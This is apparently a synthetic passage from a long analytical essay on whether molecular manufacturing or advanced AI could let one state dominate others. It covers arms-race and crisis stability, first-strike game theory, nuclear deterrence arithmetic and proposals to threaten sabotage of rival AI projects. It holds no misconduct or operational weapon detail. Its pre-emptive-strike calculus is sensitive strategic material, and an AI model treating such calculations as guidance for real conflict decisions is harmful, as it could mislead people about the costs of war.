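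5. **The leader needs few people.** Machines can do the work of soldiers, workers and officials. Drexler argued for this in the case of workers and officials. Phoenix argued for it in the case of soldiers, whom he thought a state with nanofactories would have no need to send into battle.

The conclusion depends on all five being true. If they were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. They are not really independent, since faster growth also makes it easier to finish arming while still ahead. But a strong case for fast growth cannot make up for a weak case for any of the others, and the engineering calculations in this literature are mostly about growth.

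Phoenix and Treder acknowledged that turning factory output into weapons would be difficult. They expected software to be most of the work on any weapon that responds to its surroundings, because adding a motor to a drawing is far easier than controlling one in a real robot. They knew of no detailed published study of weapons made by molecular manufacturing. They also called the balance between attack and defence one of the biggest unanswered questions. If defence turned out to be fairly easy, several armed powers could coexist, and a head start would not give any of them control over the others.

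The claim about copying is weaker than it first appears, because the same writers thought copying would be easy. Phoenix and Treder wrote that somebody could smuggle a "starter" nanofactory more easily than a stick of gum and then use it to build larger ones. Phoenix expected the cost of an independent programme to fall within a few years of the first success until fairly small groups could attempt one. His case for domination therefore requires the leader to attack before others copy the technology. A leader that hesitates because of conscience, doubts about the odds or pressure from allies may lose its chance, which would lead to the contest among several armed states that Gubrud expected.

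After winning, the leader would also have to deal with hidden factories. Phoenix warned in 2003 that once weapons or the systems that make them had spread, preventing guerrillas from using them would require inspecting "literally every cubic millimeter" or watching entire populations continuously. Phoenix and Treder added that even powerful governments had found it hard to prevent local conflicts and civil wars. A leader that destroyed every rival army might still have to search the world's buildings, year after year, for objects smaller than a suitcase, and could keep its monopoly only by watching everyone, including its own citizens.

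### Power at home

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined such a state using assemblers to fill its people's homes and streets with tiny surveillance devices. AI systems that understood speech could listen to more recordings than people ever could, so a police state would no longer have to employ a large part of the population to spy on the rest.

Drexler was more worried about states that no longer needed their people. Rulers have always depended on large numbers of people to grow food, make goods, pay taxes and fight. This gives ordinary people some power even under a dictatorship, since they can strike, hide their income or desert. Drexler argued that assemblers could take over the physical work, while advanced AI could replace engineers, administrators and even leaders. A state could then discard any of its people, in principle all of them, and still prosper.

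Drexler thought the outcome would depend on the kind of state. If a democracy stopped needing its citizens as taxpayers and bureaucrats, it could still serve them, and they might be glad of the change. A totalitarian state had less reason to keep its citizens. Such states had killed millions of their own citizens in the twentieth century, even though they needed workers and mass killing was difficult to organize. Drexler feared they might kill far more once neither obstacle remained.

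His argument relies on AI at least as much as on assemblers. A ruler with only factories would still need programmers, police and officers, any of whom might refuse an order. Phoenix and Treder thought much of the danger could arise without major advances in AI. Cheap robots and general-purpose factories might replace nearly all jobs in manufacturing, mining and transport, and many in services. If this happened quickly, large numbers of people could become economically unnecessary and therefore easier to oppress. They were more cautious about surveillance, noting that computers powerful enough for it would probably appear even without molecular manufacturing.

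Phoenix and Treder also explained how a government might begin to oppress people for defensive reasons, a result they called "destructive global governance". An unrestricted nanofactory could make any weapon it had a design for, and its user would need no skill. Most governments would want to keep such a machine away from their own citizens and from hostile populations abroad. If they also believed that an arms race would end in war, they would want to disarm rival governments, which would require an authority able to impose its policy on every nation. A successful first strike or victory in a longer war could create such an authority. International institutions might also gradually grow into one, which Phoenix and Treder did not consider especially dangerous in itself.

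They saw two opposite risks in a world authority. One was oppression or stagnation. For example, an arms-control regime might restrict access to space so tightly that nobody could settle there. They counted permanent subjugation as a terminal catastrophe even if the rulers were humane. The other risk was that badly planned controls would break down. The backlash could then be worse because the restrictions had kept people from gaining experience dealing with hostile uses of the technology.

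In his article for Nanotechnology Now, Phoenix described rule by a single power as one situation that appeared stable. The ruling power would deploy enough sensors and weapons to stop anyone else from developing molecular manufacturing. This would probably require it to oppress civilians and cripple industry and science. Only internal forces could threaten the ruling power. Phoenix expected such near-absolute power to bring disastrous corruption.

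Those internal forces might be stronger than he allowed. In 2005, Treder had imagined that molecular manufacturing would help rival groups inside countries, leading to repeated coups, civil wars and the break-up of nations into heavily armed tribes. A general could hide a nanofactory from the government if it were small enough to smuggle across a border. The officials who ran the surveillance system could hide one most easily, because they would know which places it did not cover.

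## Why did Mark Gubrud expect an unstable contest between equals?

Mark Gubrud agreed with Drexler that a state with a big enough lead in molecular manufacturing could disarm all its rivals, perhaps with few casualties, but he doubted that any state would ever have such a lead. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he argued that several powers would develop the technology at about the same time, and that each would have strong reasons to arm faster than the others and, in a crisis, to attack first.

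### Why he thought a large lead unlikely

In 1997 universities and companies in many countries were doing research that might lead to assemblers. Gubrud expected a race to begin only once assemblers seemed within reach of about a five-year effort. He expected the United States, Japan and Europe to be the leading competitors, with Russia, China, India, Israel and others joining in. He thought the United States was at most a few years ahead of its nearest rivals in the industrial technology behind its military strength, and possibly not even that.

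He also expected success to cost far more the earlier a country tried to achieve it. A lead of a few years might take a very large budget, and he thought governments would be too sceptical to pay for it unless they faced a threat like the one that prompted the Manhattan Project. Otherwise researchers would have to justify their work with products that sold, and the industry would probably develop in several countries at once. For the same reason, countries that could not afford a project on that scale might not be far behind.

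A government might still fund a rush to develop molecular manufacturing and get there first. Gubrud thought it would then have at most a few years to choose between imposing a world order that suppressed competitors and facing an armed rival. He expected it to hesitate, because nuclear weapons would deter it for a long time. The leaders of a democracy would probably also find it abhorrent to attack a large country without provocation, even if that country had lost its nuclear weapons.

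The argument from cost is weaker than the argument from hesitation. Even if factories took a month to double in number, a two-year lead would give the leader nearly 17 million times as many as its rival, until it ran short of energy or materials. A contest between equals therefore requires the leader to hold back while the others catch up. Gubrud stated this condition when he wrote that several armed powers would emerge "under the assumption of peaceful armed coexistence". His forecast depends at least as much on how politicians behave as on how research spreads.

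He still thought fear of a large lead was "the most compelling reason to expect a nanotechnic arms race". In the 1990s other countries let the United States outspend them because keeping up would have been expensive and they had little reason to try. Cheap weapons would make keeping up affordable, and no government would want an army that was helpless against a neighbour's. Even a government that thought a rival was unlikely to get far ahead could still join the race, because the consequences of being wrong would be so bad.

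### Arms races that reward a head start

Cold War strategists distinguished two kinds of stability in a military rivalry. A rivalry has arms-race stability when neither side gains much by building weapons faster than the other, and crisis stability when neither gains much by striking first in a confrontation. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), an American think tank, defines both for nuclear weapons, as the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force and to use nuclear weapons first. Gubrud applied the ideas to weapons of every kind. He also counted mobilizing, moving forces forward and seizing territory as first moves that could make a crisis unstable.

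In an ordinary arms race, a state that responds slowly loses little. With molecular manufacturing, Gubrud wrote, it would fall behind by a factor of roughly two for each generation of replicators it lost. The table shows the advantage a one-week head start would give a state over an otherwise identical rival while both were still growing.

| Time for production to double | Advantage from starting a week earlier |
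|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.003 to 1 |
| 1 month | 1.2 to 1 |
| 3 days | 5 to 1 |
| 10 hours | 114,000 to 1 |

Gubrud thought that an advantage of only a few to one might guarantee the success of a surprise attack. Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat from the First World War, gives this some support, though real battles are much more complicated. In the model, if two sides with equally good weapons fire at each other until one has none left, a side that starts with three times as many weapons loses only about 6 percent of them.

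On these figures, an arms race could be unstable even if production took much longer to double than the fifteen minutes Gubrud suggested. If electricity shortages stretched the doubling time to three days, a state that started a week early would still have a dangerous advantage. If doubling took a month, a week's head start would not give a dangerous advantage, and governments would have some time to talk.

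Rivals would also have reasons to start in secret. Gubrud thought it unrealistic to assume two states would be exactly matched, since one would have faster replicators, better weapons or more territory. The weaker state might begin its build-up early to compensate, then feel it had to use its advantage before losing it. Or an established power might notice a challenger growing quickly and attack while still ahead.

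The states could agree not to build, but each would know that the others could change their minds. Gubrud thought it very unlikely that countries able to multiply their arsenals many times over at low cost would refrain for long. Altmann came to a similar conclusion in a 2006 book on military nanotechnology, writing that nearly unlimited cheap weapons "would contradict the very idea of quantitative arms control" (quoted in History News Network's *The nanobot will always get through*). A treaty limit on missiles is useful partly because a country that breaks it needs months or years to build enough missiles to matter, which gives the other parties time to respond.

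Gubrud drew a historical warning from the years between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. For much of that time, American forces were prepared to launch a massive nuclear attack if a major war seemed inevitable. Then long-range missiles cut the warning of a Soviet attack to minutes, and American planners had to assume that their bombers might be destroyed before they could take off. Gubrud thought a few accidents or bad decisions in 1962 could have led to nuclear war. The two sides survived those years and later found a steadier balance, but they had more than a decade to learn. He feared that molecular manufacturing would bring several such changes in quick succession.

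### Forces within reach of each other

During the Cold War, a country could hide missile submarines in the ocean and be fairly sure that some would survive to retaliate. Gubrud expected vast numbers of tiny sensors to make it impossible to hide anything so large. Late in an arms race, small armed machines from both sides would fill the seas. Because nobody owns the high seas, the two fleets would occupy the same water. The same would happen in Earth orbit.

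An attacker could then order all its machines to fire at their nearest enemies simultaneously. The defender could program its own machines to fire back automatically, but they would still need time to detect the attack, process the information and pass it on. As the build-up put more machines in the same space, the distance between them would shrink and they could hit their targets sooner, which would increase the attacker's advantage.

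Suppose each side put a million tonnes of machines into the sea, in the form of a billion one-kilogram machines. If both sides spread them evenly through the world's 1.3 billion cubic kilometres of ocean, opposing machines would be roughly a kilometre apart. To halve that distance, each side would need eight times as many machines, which takes only three doublings. The balance of forces would be the same, but a surprise attack would take half as long.

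Judging by these numbers, the seas would have to become extraordinarily crowded before surprise was decisive. A fast torpedo takes about 40 seconds to travel a kilometre, and an automatic weapon could easily fire back in that time. Smaller machines would help the attacker. If each weighed a milligram, the same million tonnes of them would be spaced about ten metres apart, although they would swim slowly and carry little. Gubrud expected useful weapons to have a minimum size.

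Gubrud's argument is stronger for space, where a beam weapon could hit a satellite at or near the speed of light, leaving little or no time for warning. On land, borders would keep most of the two forces apart, so the time needed to attack would not keep shrinking as the forces grew. That time might still be very short, because better materials and engines would make missiles faster. A country with such missiles along its border would suffer a heavy attack in the first minutes of a war unless it struck first.

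Gubrud expected each side to try to capture samples of the other's machines, test its defences and spy inside its territory. A commander might also believe that a war could be confined to the sea and space, away from cities, and that belief would make it easier to start one.

### When waiting stops paying

A state may prefer peace to any war and still attack because it expects to be attacked. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational opponents could go to war this way, each afraid because the other is afraid. The small game below shows how this could happen. The numbers are how much one state values each outcome, and its rival has the same preferences.

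| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 10 | 0 |
| State strikes | 8 | 3 |

If the state knows that its rival will wait, it should wait too, because 10 is better than 8. If it knows that its rival will strike, it should also strike, because 3 is better than 0. Usually it doesn't know which the rival will do, so let q be the probability that the rival strikes. Waiting is then worth 10(1 − q) on average, and striking is worth 8(1 − q) + 3q. The two are equal when q is 0.4, so striking is the better choice once the state thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance of attack.

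More generally, let a be what the state loses by attacking a rival that would have waited (here 10 − 8 = 2), and let b be what it saves by striking when the rival strikes too (here 3 − 0 = 3). The state should wait only if

q < a / (a + b).

If both sides have well-protected forces, attacking a peaceful rival might be worth 4, and being caught by surprise might be worth 2. Then a is 6 and b is 1, and the state should wait unless it thinks the chance that its rival will attack is above 86 percent. If the forces are so mixed together that a surprise attack wins almost everything, attacking a peaceful rival might be worth 9.5, and being caught by surprise might be worth nothing. The threshold then falls to 14 percent, even though peace is still the best outcome for both.

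Fear of an attack can also make an attack more likely, as Schelling suggested. Suppose that in the first game neither government is sure what kind of opponent it has. There is a 20 percent chance that the other is aggressive and will strike regardless, and a 25 percent chance that it is nervous and will strike if it sees more than a 15 percent chance of being attacked. Otherwise it is an ordinary government with the 40 percent threshold. The 20 percent chance of facing an aggressive opponent is enough to make a nervous government strike. That raises the chance of attack to 45 percent, which is enough to make an ordinary government strike too. War is then certain, even though each government has a 55 percent chance of being ordinary.

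The game leaves out everything a state could do except wait or attack, such as negotiating, backing down or moving its forces away. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, identified four general conditions under which rivals never attack, even though striking first would give them an advantage. He was responding to the worry that states might strike first even when the victim could still do terrible damage in return. His result is therefore less reassuring when one side could hope to destroy the other's ability to retaliate.

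The possibility of a bargain also makes this kind of war less likely. According to *Preemptive War*, a set of teaching notes from Game Theory 101, a pre-emptive war happens when the advantage of striking first is greater than the costs of fighting, which is rare. Suppose two equally strong states are in a dispute, and each has an even chance of winning a war that neither starts by surprise. Striking first raises a state's chance of winning by f, and fighting costs each side c, measured as a share of the value in dispute. A state that strikes first can then expect ½ + f − c. A peaceful division can give each side at least this much only if f is no larger than c. If a first strike raised the chance of winning by 30 percentage points, a bargain would be possible only if war cost each side at least 30 percent of the value in dispute.

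Gubrud's scenario would make a bargain harder to reach in two ways. Mixed forces would increase the advantage of striking first, and a war between machines far from any city might seem likely to do little harm. According to the teaching notes, even a first-strike advantage smaller than the losses from war would narrow the range of agreements both sides would accept, and so could contribute to wars that began for other reasons.

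But danger can also make states more careful. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager (2024) used a formal model to show that an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons sharply lowers the probability of conventional war. If governments knew that a clash between a few machines at sea could set off an all-out attack, they might avoid the skirmishes that Gubrud expected. They would still have to control the machines well enough to prevent an accidental clash.

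### Fewer reasons to keep the peace

Military incentives matter most when states have disputes. Gubrud expected molecular manufacturing to create new disputes while removing one of the main reasons to settle them. Countries would make what they needed from local materials, so they would trade less in both raw materials and finished goods, and their governments would lose a shared interest in a stable world.

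Treder made this argument the centre of his 2005 essay. He thought the threat of mutual nuclear destruction and countries' dependence on one another had prevented a third world war. A country that could supply itself would have less reason to stay on good terms with the others. Treder considered the possibility that countries would get along better if they no longer competed for markets or needed imported oil, but he did not expect it. He also pointed out that governments can track nuclear programmes more easily than they could track nanofactories. A government unsure of what a rival had built might be cautious, or it might be tempted to attack before the rival could build more.

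Vandermolen likewise expected a decline in trade to weaken "peace through interdependence" and thought isolationism might become more attractive. An isolationist country might arm itself heavily, but it would have fewer reasons to interfere abroad, so the effect on the risk of war is hard to predict.

Trade has not been a very reliable safeguard in the past. The European powers traded heavily with one another before they went to war in 1914. Trade also causes disputes. In the arms-race scenario from *Unbounding the Future*, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, squabbles over trade spoil cooperation on the new technology and help keep the research secret. Some trade would also continue. Early nanofactories would work mainly with carbon and hydrogen, so countries would still want metals from abroad, and they could go on selling designs, software and services. The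 claim that trade would fall is better supported than the claim that this would lead to war.

Gubrud thought the disputes hardest to settle would be over resources that nobody could previously exploit. Within a few years of its invention, molecular manufacturing could make large-scale mining and construction possible in the oceans, in Antarctica and in space. Some governments would want to share these places as the common heritage of mankind, while others would say they belonged to whoever arrived first and might send weapons to protect their claims. He believed this could divide even friendly democracies. Treaties already restrict national claims in Antarctica and outer space, but they have not yet been tested by a technology that makes large-scale exploitation cheap.

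If two evenly matched states had used up their energy and materials at home, the arms race would also give them a reason to compete for the same seabed or asteroid, where their forces would be most exposed to surprise attack.

Gubrud feared that job losses might bring demagogues to power, which could add to the danger. He thought poorer countries that had lived by selling labour or raw materials would depend on the leading powers for access to the technology, and that those powers might then compete for their loyalty, in a partial return to imperialism. These are guesses about politics, and Gubrud admitted that a "harmonious, golden age of plenty" also seemed possible. His case for unstable arms races does not depend on all of these guesses being right, since he thought separate armed forces within reach of each other could start a confrontation even without ill will.

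### Matched stockpiles and knowledge of the rival

Vandermolen expected arms races that would last only weeks or months and break out repeatedly around the world. In an endnote, he allowed that they could steady some rivalries if both sides built only conventional weapons and their stockpiles matched, but he called it naive to depend on this. The table of head starts supports his doubt, because stockpiles that match might no longer do so a few days later. They could match again once both sides had reached the same limit on energy or materials, but the rivals would have to get through the period before then and keep the limits equal afterward.

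Research on technology races shows that states are only sometimes safer when they know exactly how far their rivals have got. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to develop a powerful and dangerous military technology, and gives nanotechnology as one possible example. Each state chooses how much of its research capability to give up for safety. The winner uses the technology and, if it has cut corners, may cause a disaster that harms both states equally.

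The result depends heavily on decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance affects the chance of winning. When luck matters a great deal, a state gains little by cutting corners, so both states are careful. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous. If the states then learn each other's positions, they compete less when they are far apart but cut back sharply on safety when they are close.

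The difference can be large in an extreme case. Suppose the better performer always wins, each state regards its rival's success as no better than a disaster, and each state's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, where giving up 1 unit makes a state completely safe. The paper's formulas then give a 33 percent chance of disaster if each state knows only its own capability, 42 percent if both capabilities are public, and zero if neither state knows either capability.

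Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in less decisive races. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main numerical example, the order reverses once a race is decisive enough that a state half a unit ahead would win about 95 percent of the time. They had to calculate most of the public cases numerically, because the equations have an exact solution only in the extreme case. They did prove that not knowing one's own capability is never more dangerous than knowing it privately, and that greater decisiveness never lowers the risk in either case.

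They used the Cold War to illustrate both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States raced to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented that race. But the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that a close rival was ahead, which helped to start the space race.

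Early research on assemblers would probably resemble a race with low decisiveness, since nobody knows which approach will work. A race to expand working nanofactories would be highly decisive, because a delay of days could matter. The model therefore suggests that openness would do more good early than late. It also supports part of Gubrud's argument, that a close race between hostile states is especially dangerous when a small lead gives a large advantage.

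But the disaster in the model is an accident caused by poor safety, while Gubrud mainly feared a deliberate attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that a state might attack to stop a rival's progress, then set that possibility aside to study accidents. They also assume that both states are already racing, so they cannot use the model to test whether fear of a large lead would start a race.

A country that is behind may also choose not to take the risk. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state does not use a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivalry is only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable. This gives some hope for rivalries between countries that trade and talk, but less for the bitter, evenly matched confrontation that Gubrud had in mind.

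Historical studies of arms races do not settle the matter either. Early work reviewed by Emery-Xu and colleagues found that rapid arming and war tend to occur together. A later study found that brief bursts of arming do not raise the risk of war, which is a difficulty for Gubrud's argument because his arms race might last only days. Another found that most arms races raise the risk of conflict, except those between bitter rivals and those involving nuclear weapons. None of these cases involved production that could double in a week, and in the nuclear races each side had reason to fear that it would lose its own cities even if its attack succeeded.

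## Would nuclear weapons deter the leader?

Even the state with the most nanofactories could lose its cities to a rival's existing missiles. The forecast that one power will dominate assumes that rivals cannot deter the leader, which is hardest to defend when a rival has nuclear weapons. To gain a decisive military advantage over such a rival, the leader would have to disable nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons, stop them in flight or accept terrible damage. In 1997, Gubrud considered whether molecular manufacturing could make such an advantage possible and found strong arguments on both sides.

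### How molecular manufacturing might weaken deterrence

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud imagined self-copying machines digging deep shelters for a country's whole population. He thought the digging might take only days once a country had enough assemblers. Sealed life-support systems would keep out contamination from the surface, and fast transport might empty the cities within a few hours. People spread out deep underground would be much harder to kill, though no one could survive inside a nuclear fireball. A nuclear power that started digging would alarm its rivals. A country without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, might feel freer to build shelters, and nuclear powers might then find it hard to resist doing the same.

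The same factories could make small, capable interceptors in almost any number. A country might also send tiny devices into a rival's territory in peacetime to spy on its weapons and later disable them. Governments have usually tolerated spying, so a country that found such devices might not know whether a war had begun, though Gubrud thought the discovery could be its last warning. He believed a sufficiently advanced power using all these methods could disarm even the United States of 1997 "with assured impunity".

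Shelters would save people but not their homes, ports or farmland, so a leader with perfect shelters would still have a great deal to lose. The rest of the case depends on how well the interceptors and the disarming attack would work.

### Why a 99 percent defence might not be enough

A defence against nuclear weapons has to be nearly perfect, because one warhead can destroy the centre of a city. Suppose a rival launches 1,000 warheads and the defence has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. On average, 10 will get through, enough to kill millions of people. If each interception succeeds or fails independently, the chance of stopping all 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Even a 50 percent chance of stopping them all would require a 99.93 percent chance of stopping each one.

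The leader could improve its odds by destroying most of the rival's warheads before launch. The table assumes the rival starts with 1,000 warheads and the defence still stops 99 percent of those launched.

| Destroyed before launch | Launched | Average number getting through | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 90% | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
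| 99.9% | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relates these odds to a leader's willingness to attack. Let π be the chance that a first strike prevents all retaliation, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of mounting the attack. The leader gains from attacking only if victory is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

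If the leader loses little in the attack itself, attacking is worthwhile in the second row only if it values victory at more than 1.7 times the damage from retaliation. In the third row, victory has to be worth only about a tenth of that damage. A government that expected to rule the world, or feared that its rival soon would, might accept a 10 percent risk of losing a city, though most governments would probably still hesitate.

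They would also have to trust the numbers, even though nobody could test the whole attack in advance. If the defence really stopped only 95 percent of warheads, the risk in the third row would be 40 percent. The failures might not be independent, because one decoy that fooled every interceptor could let most of the warheads through.

### Why Gubrud expected deterrence to last, but not forever

A threatened state could also get more warheads through by building more weapons, hiding them better or finding new ways to deliver them. In the example, an arsenal ten times as large would cancel the benefit of destroying 99 percent of the warheads instead of 90 percent. Gubrud thought that, with conventional technology, China or India could build tens of thousands of warheads in about a decade, and a country with American resources could build hundreds of thousands.

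As evidence, Gubrud wrote that the world had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945 and that stockpiles had peaked in the mid-1980s at close to 50,000. His production total is close to later estimates, but his peak is too low. The Federation of American Scientists puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and the total in early 2025 at a little over 12,000. The higher peak supports his point that states can build very large arsenals without new technology. But today's arsenals are only about a sixth as large as they were at the peak, so a disarming attack would have fewer targets.

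Gubrud also found it easy to imagine molecular manufacturing quickly producing millions of warheads. This is less convincing, because nanofactories could not make the uranium or plutonium. They could speed up the building of mines and processing plants, but the supply of nuclear material would probably still grow much more slowly than the supply of interceptors. A country without nanofactories would be even worse off, because enlarging its arsenal could take a decade, while the leader's nanofactories could double in number within days. It would have to enlarge its arsenal before the leader's factories worked, or rely on quicker measures such as dispersal and decoys.

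Radiation would help the threatened state by damaging the leader's molecular machines. Gubrud expected such machines, especially early ones, to be unusually vulnerable to it. Designers could make them more resistant, but he thought this would substantially reduce their performance. He feared that states would respond with weapons that spread radioactivity over whole regions, killing people as well as disabling machines.

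Gubrud therefore expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until molecular machines had reached "a very refined state of development". Before then, the machines would be fragile and the defences incomplete. By the time they were good enough, he expected other countries to have them too. The domination forecast depends on deterrence failing while the leader is still ahead, and Gubrud thought the lead would probably disappear first.

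Gubrud nevertheless concluded that deterrence would eventually become obsolete. He thought no armed peace between rivals with molecular manufacturing could be stable, because their forces would be so close together that whichever side struck first would have an advantage. Treder likewise doubted that such rivals could settle into a balance like the Cold War's. But Gubrud admitted that huge nuclear arsenals "ought to serve as a sufficient deterrent", and even imagined a new and more terrifying balance of terror. His claim that this balance would break down is weaker than his argument that deterrence would last through the early years, because it depends on commanders losing their nerve or believing that they could keep a war away from their cities.

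### Could advanced AI disarm a nuclear power?

Since 2025, researchers have debated whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, could defeat nuclear deterrence. Much of the debate concerns a "splendid first strike", which destroys a rival's entire nuclear arsenal.

The political scientist James Fearon expects deterrence to hold. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argued that AGI would not give a state a perfect defence or a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. The attack would be enormously complicated, the attacker could not rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements and other ways to deliver its weapons. On this view, even a state with a huge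 economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made a similar case in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* and in a 2026 interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. They considered attacks on the weapons and on the networks that control them, as well as missile defence. AI might combine faint signals from many sensors to find submarines, but it would have to find all of them at once, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Destroying the control networks might not be enough either. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister may have ordered their commanders to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

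Winter-Levy and Lalwani also pointed out that many countermeasures are simple. A country can hide missile trucks under netting, build dummies or drive the trucks faster, even if its AI is worse than its rival's. Edward Geist, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, expects that AI might also help the hider by acting as a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

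Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, disagrees. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been possible in principle but far too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. A country with a large AI lead could automate most of the design, testing and paperwork that make military equipment expensive. If its interceptors then cost only $100,000, building more of them would make sense, and a rival without such AI could not keep up.

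Pimpale's figures only partly support this. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but his example needs a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would bring the cost of an interceptor down to that of a missile, which might still be enough for a much richer country. At two rocket companies he examined, research and development took 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales took 21 to 22 percent. Making all of that work free would reduce costs only two- or threefold, so the rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale gives reasons to expect some of this, such as that a specialized part can cost many times as much as its materials.

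Gubrud's argument for cheap interceptors was similar, but he expected factories to do the physical work and copy themselves. If molecular manufacturing performed as its proponents hoped, it could reduce costs much more than automated design alone. Gubrud and Pimpale also each describe a way moral restraint could weaken. Gubrud thought a leader might disarm its rivals without using nuclear weapons and with few casualties. Pimpale thinks that more accurate and much smaller nuclear weapons could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands.

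Some of the disagreement is about how much damage a leader would accept. Winter-Levy described two schools of thought. Many academics think that destroying 90 percent of a rival's weapons would be nearly useless, because the remaining 10 percent would be devastating. American policy has long followed the other view, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so limiting the damage is worth trying. A government that holds this second view might attack, or threaten to, even if it expected to be harmed.

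Even if deterrence held, it would protect only some countries and some interests. Winter-Levy noted that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet can do little to coerce it on the matters it cares about most. Most countries have no nuclear weapons. A leader deterred from invading Russia or China might still dominate many weaker states, or take control of resources in space that its rivals would not risk a nuclear war to defend.

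### Whether rivals would have time to respond

Most people who expect deterrence to hold assume that the threatened state has time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could create dangerous periods when one side has a new ability and the other has not yet adapted. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives an example of slow adaptation. Builders began the first of a new class of American missile submarines in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031. A state could put up netting much sooner, but it could not replace a vulnerable fleet in a year.

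Armed forces also need time to adopt new technology. Winter-Levy expects testing, training and political approval to slow an attacker even if AI improves overnight. Mitre (2025), a researcher at RAND, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that adopting a new technology well had historically mattered more than inventing it first. He also warned that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that left the victim unable to retaliate with a cyberattack of its own. Such an attack would not by itself remove the victim's nuclear weapons.

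Winter-Levy thinks a sudden improvement in analysing existing intelligence would be particularly hard for rivals to notice. They could more easily see a country filling the oceans with sensors or building a vast missile defence. Molecular manufacturing would threaten nuclear forces mainly through this kind of visible construction. That might give rivals more warning than better software would, but it would be of little use if the factories doubled every few days.

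Fear of a disarming strike could cause a war even if such a strike were impossible. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argued that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology. A government that thought its rival was about to overcome its nuclear weapons might attack first. It might also spread out its weapons and let lower-ranking officers launch them. Winter-Levy warned that these measures would make retaliation more certain but accidents more likely.

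### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A threatened state could instead try to stop its rival from finishing the technology. "Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposed a version of this called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one country came close to building superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything), its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covert interference and cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres.

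Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defended MAIM against its critics. They argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overcome nuclear deterrence, so it would be too dangerous for its rivals to wait. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of disrupting the project before it succeeds, so it does not need weapons that can survive a first strike. They also think MAIM can work when nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. They suggested that countries warn one another against letting AI systems take over all AI research, and agree on inspections that might eventually supplement spying and sabotage.

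Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a country that gave up its project would be accepting a certain loss to avoid a possible one. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the threat could still slow the project by forcing the country to spend money on protection, and could steer it away from the riskiest methods. These benefits are smaller than preventing the race.

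The saboteurs would also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that the United States and China could miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary work for one. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the final stage to take months or years, long enough to intervene, but another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it might take only days or weeks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if countries protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The country under attack might have nuclear weapons too, so the saboteur would again have to decide whether to risk retaliation.

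Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* distinguishes the prediction that countries will make such threats from the claim that they should. A simple game in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* supports only the prediction. In the game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each has a reason to sabotage the other. Other RAND researchers have suggested less aggressive policies. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's advances, whoever is ahead.

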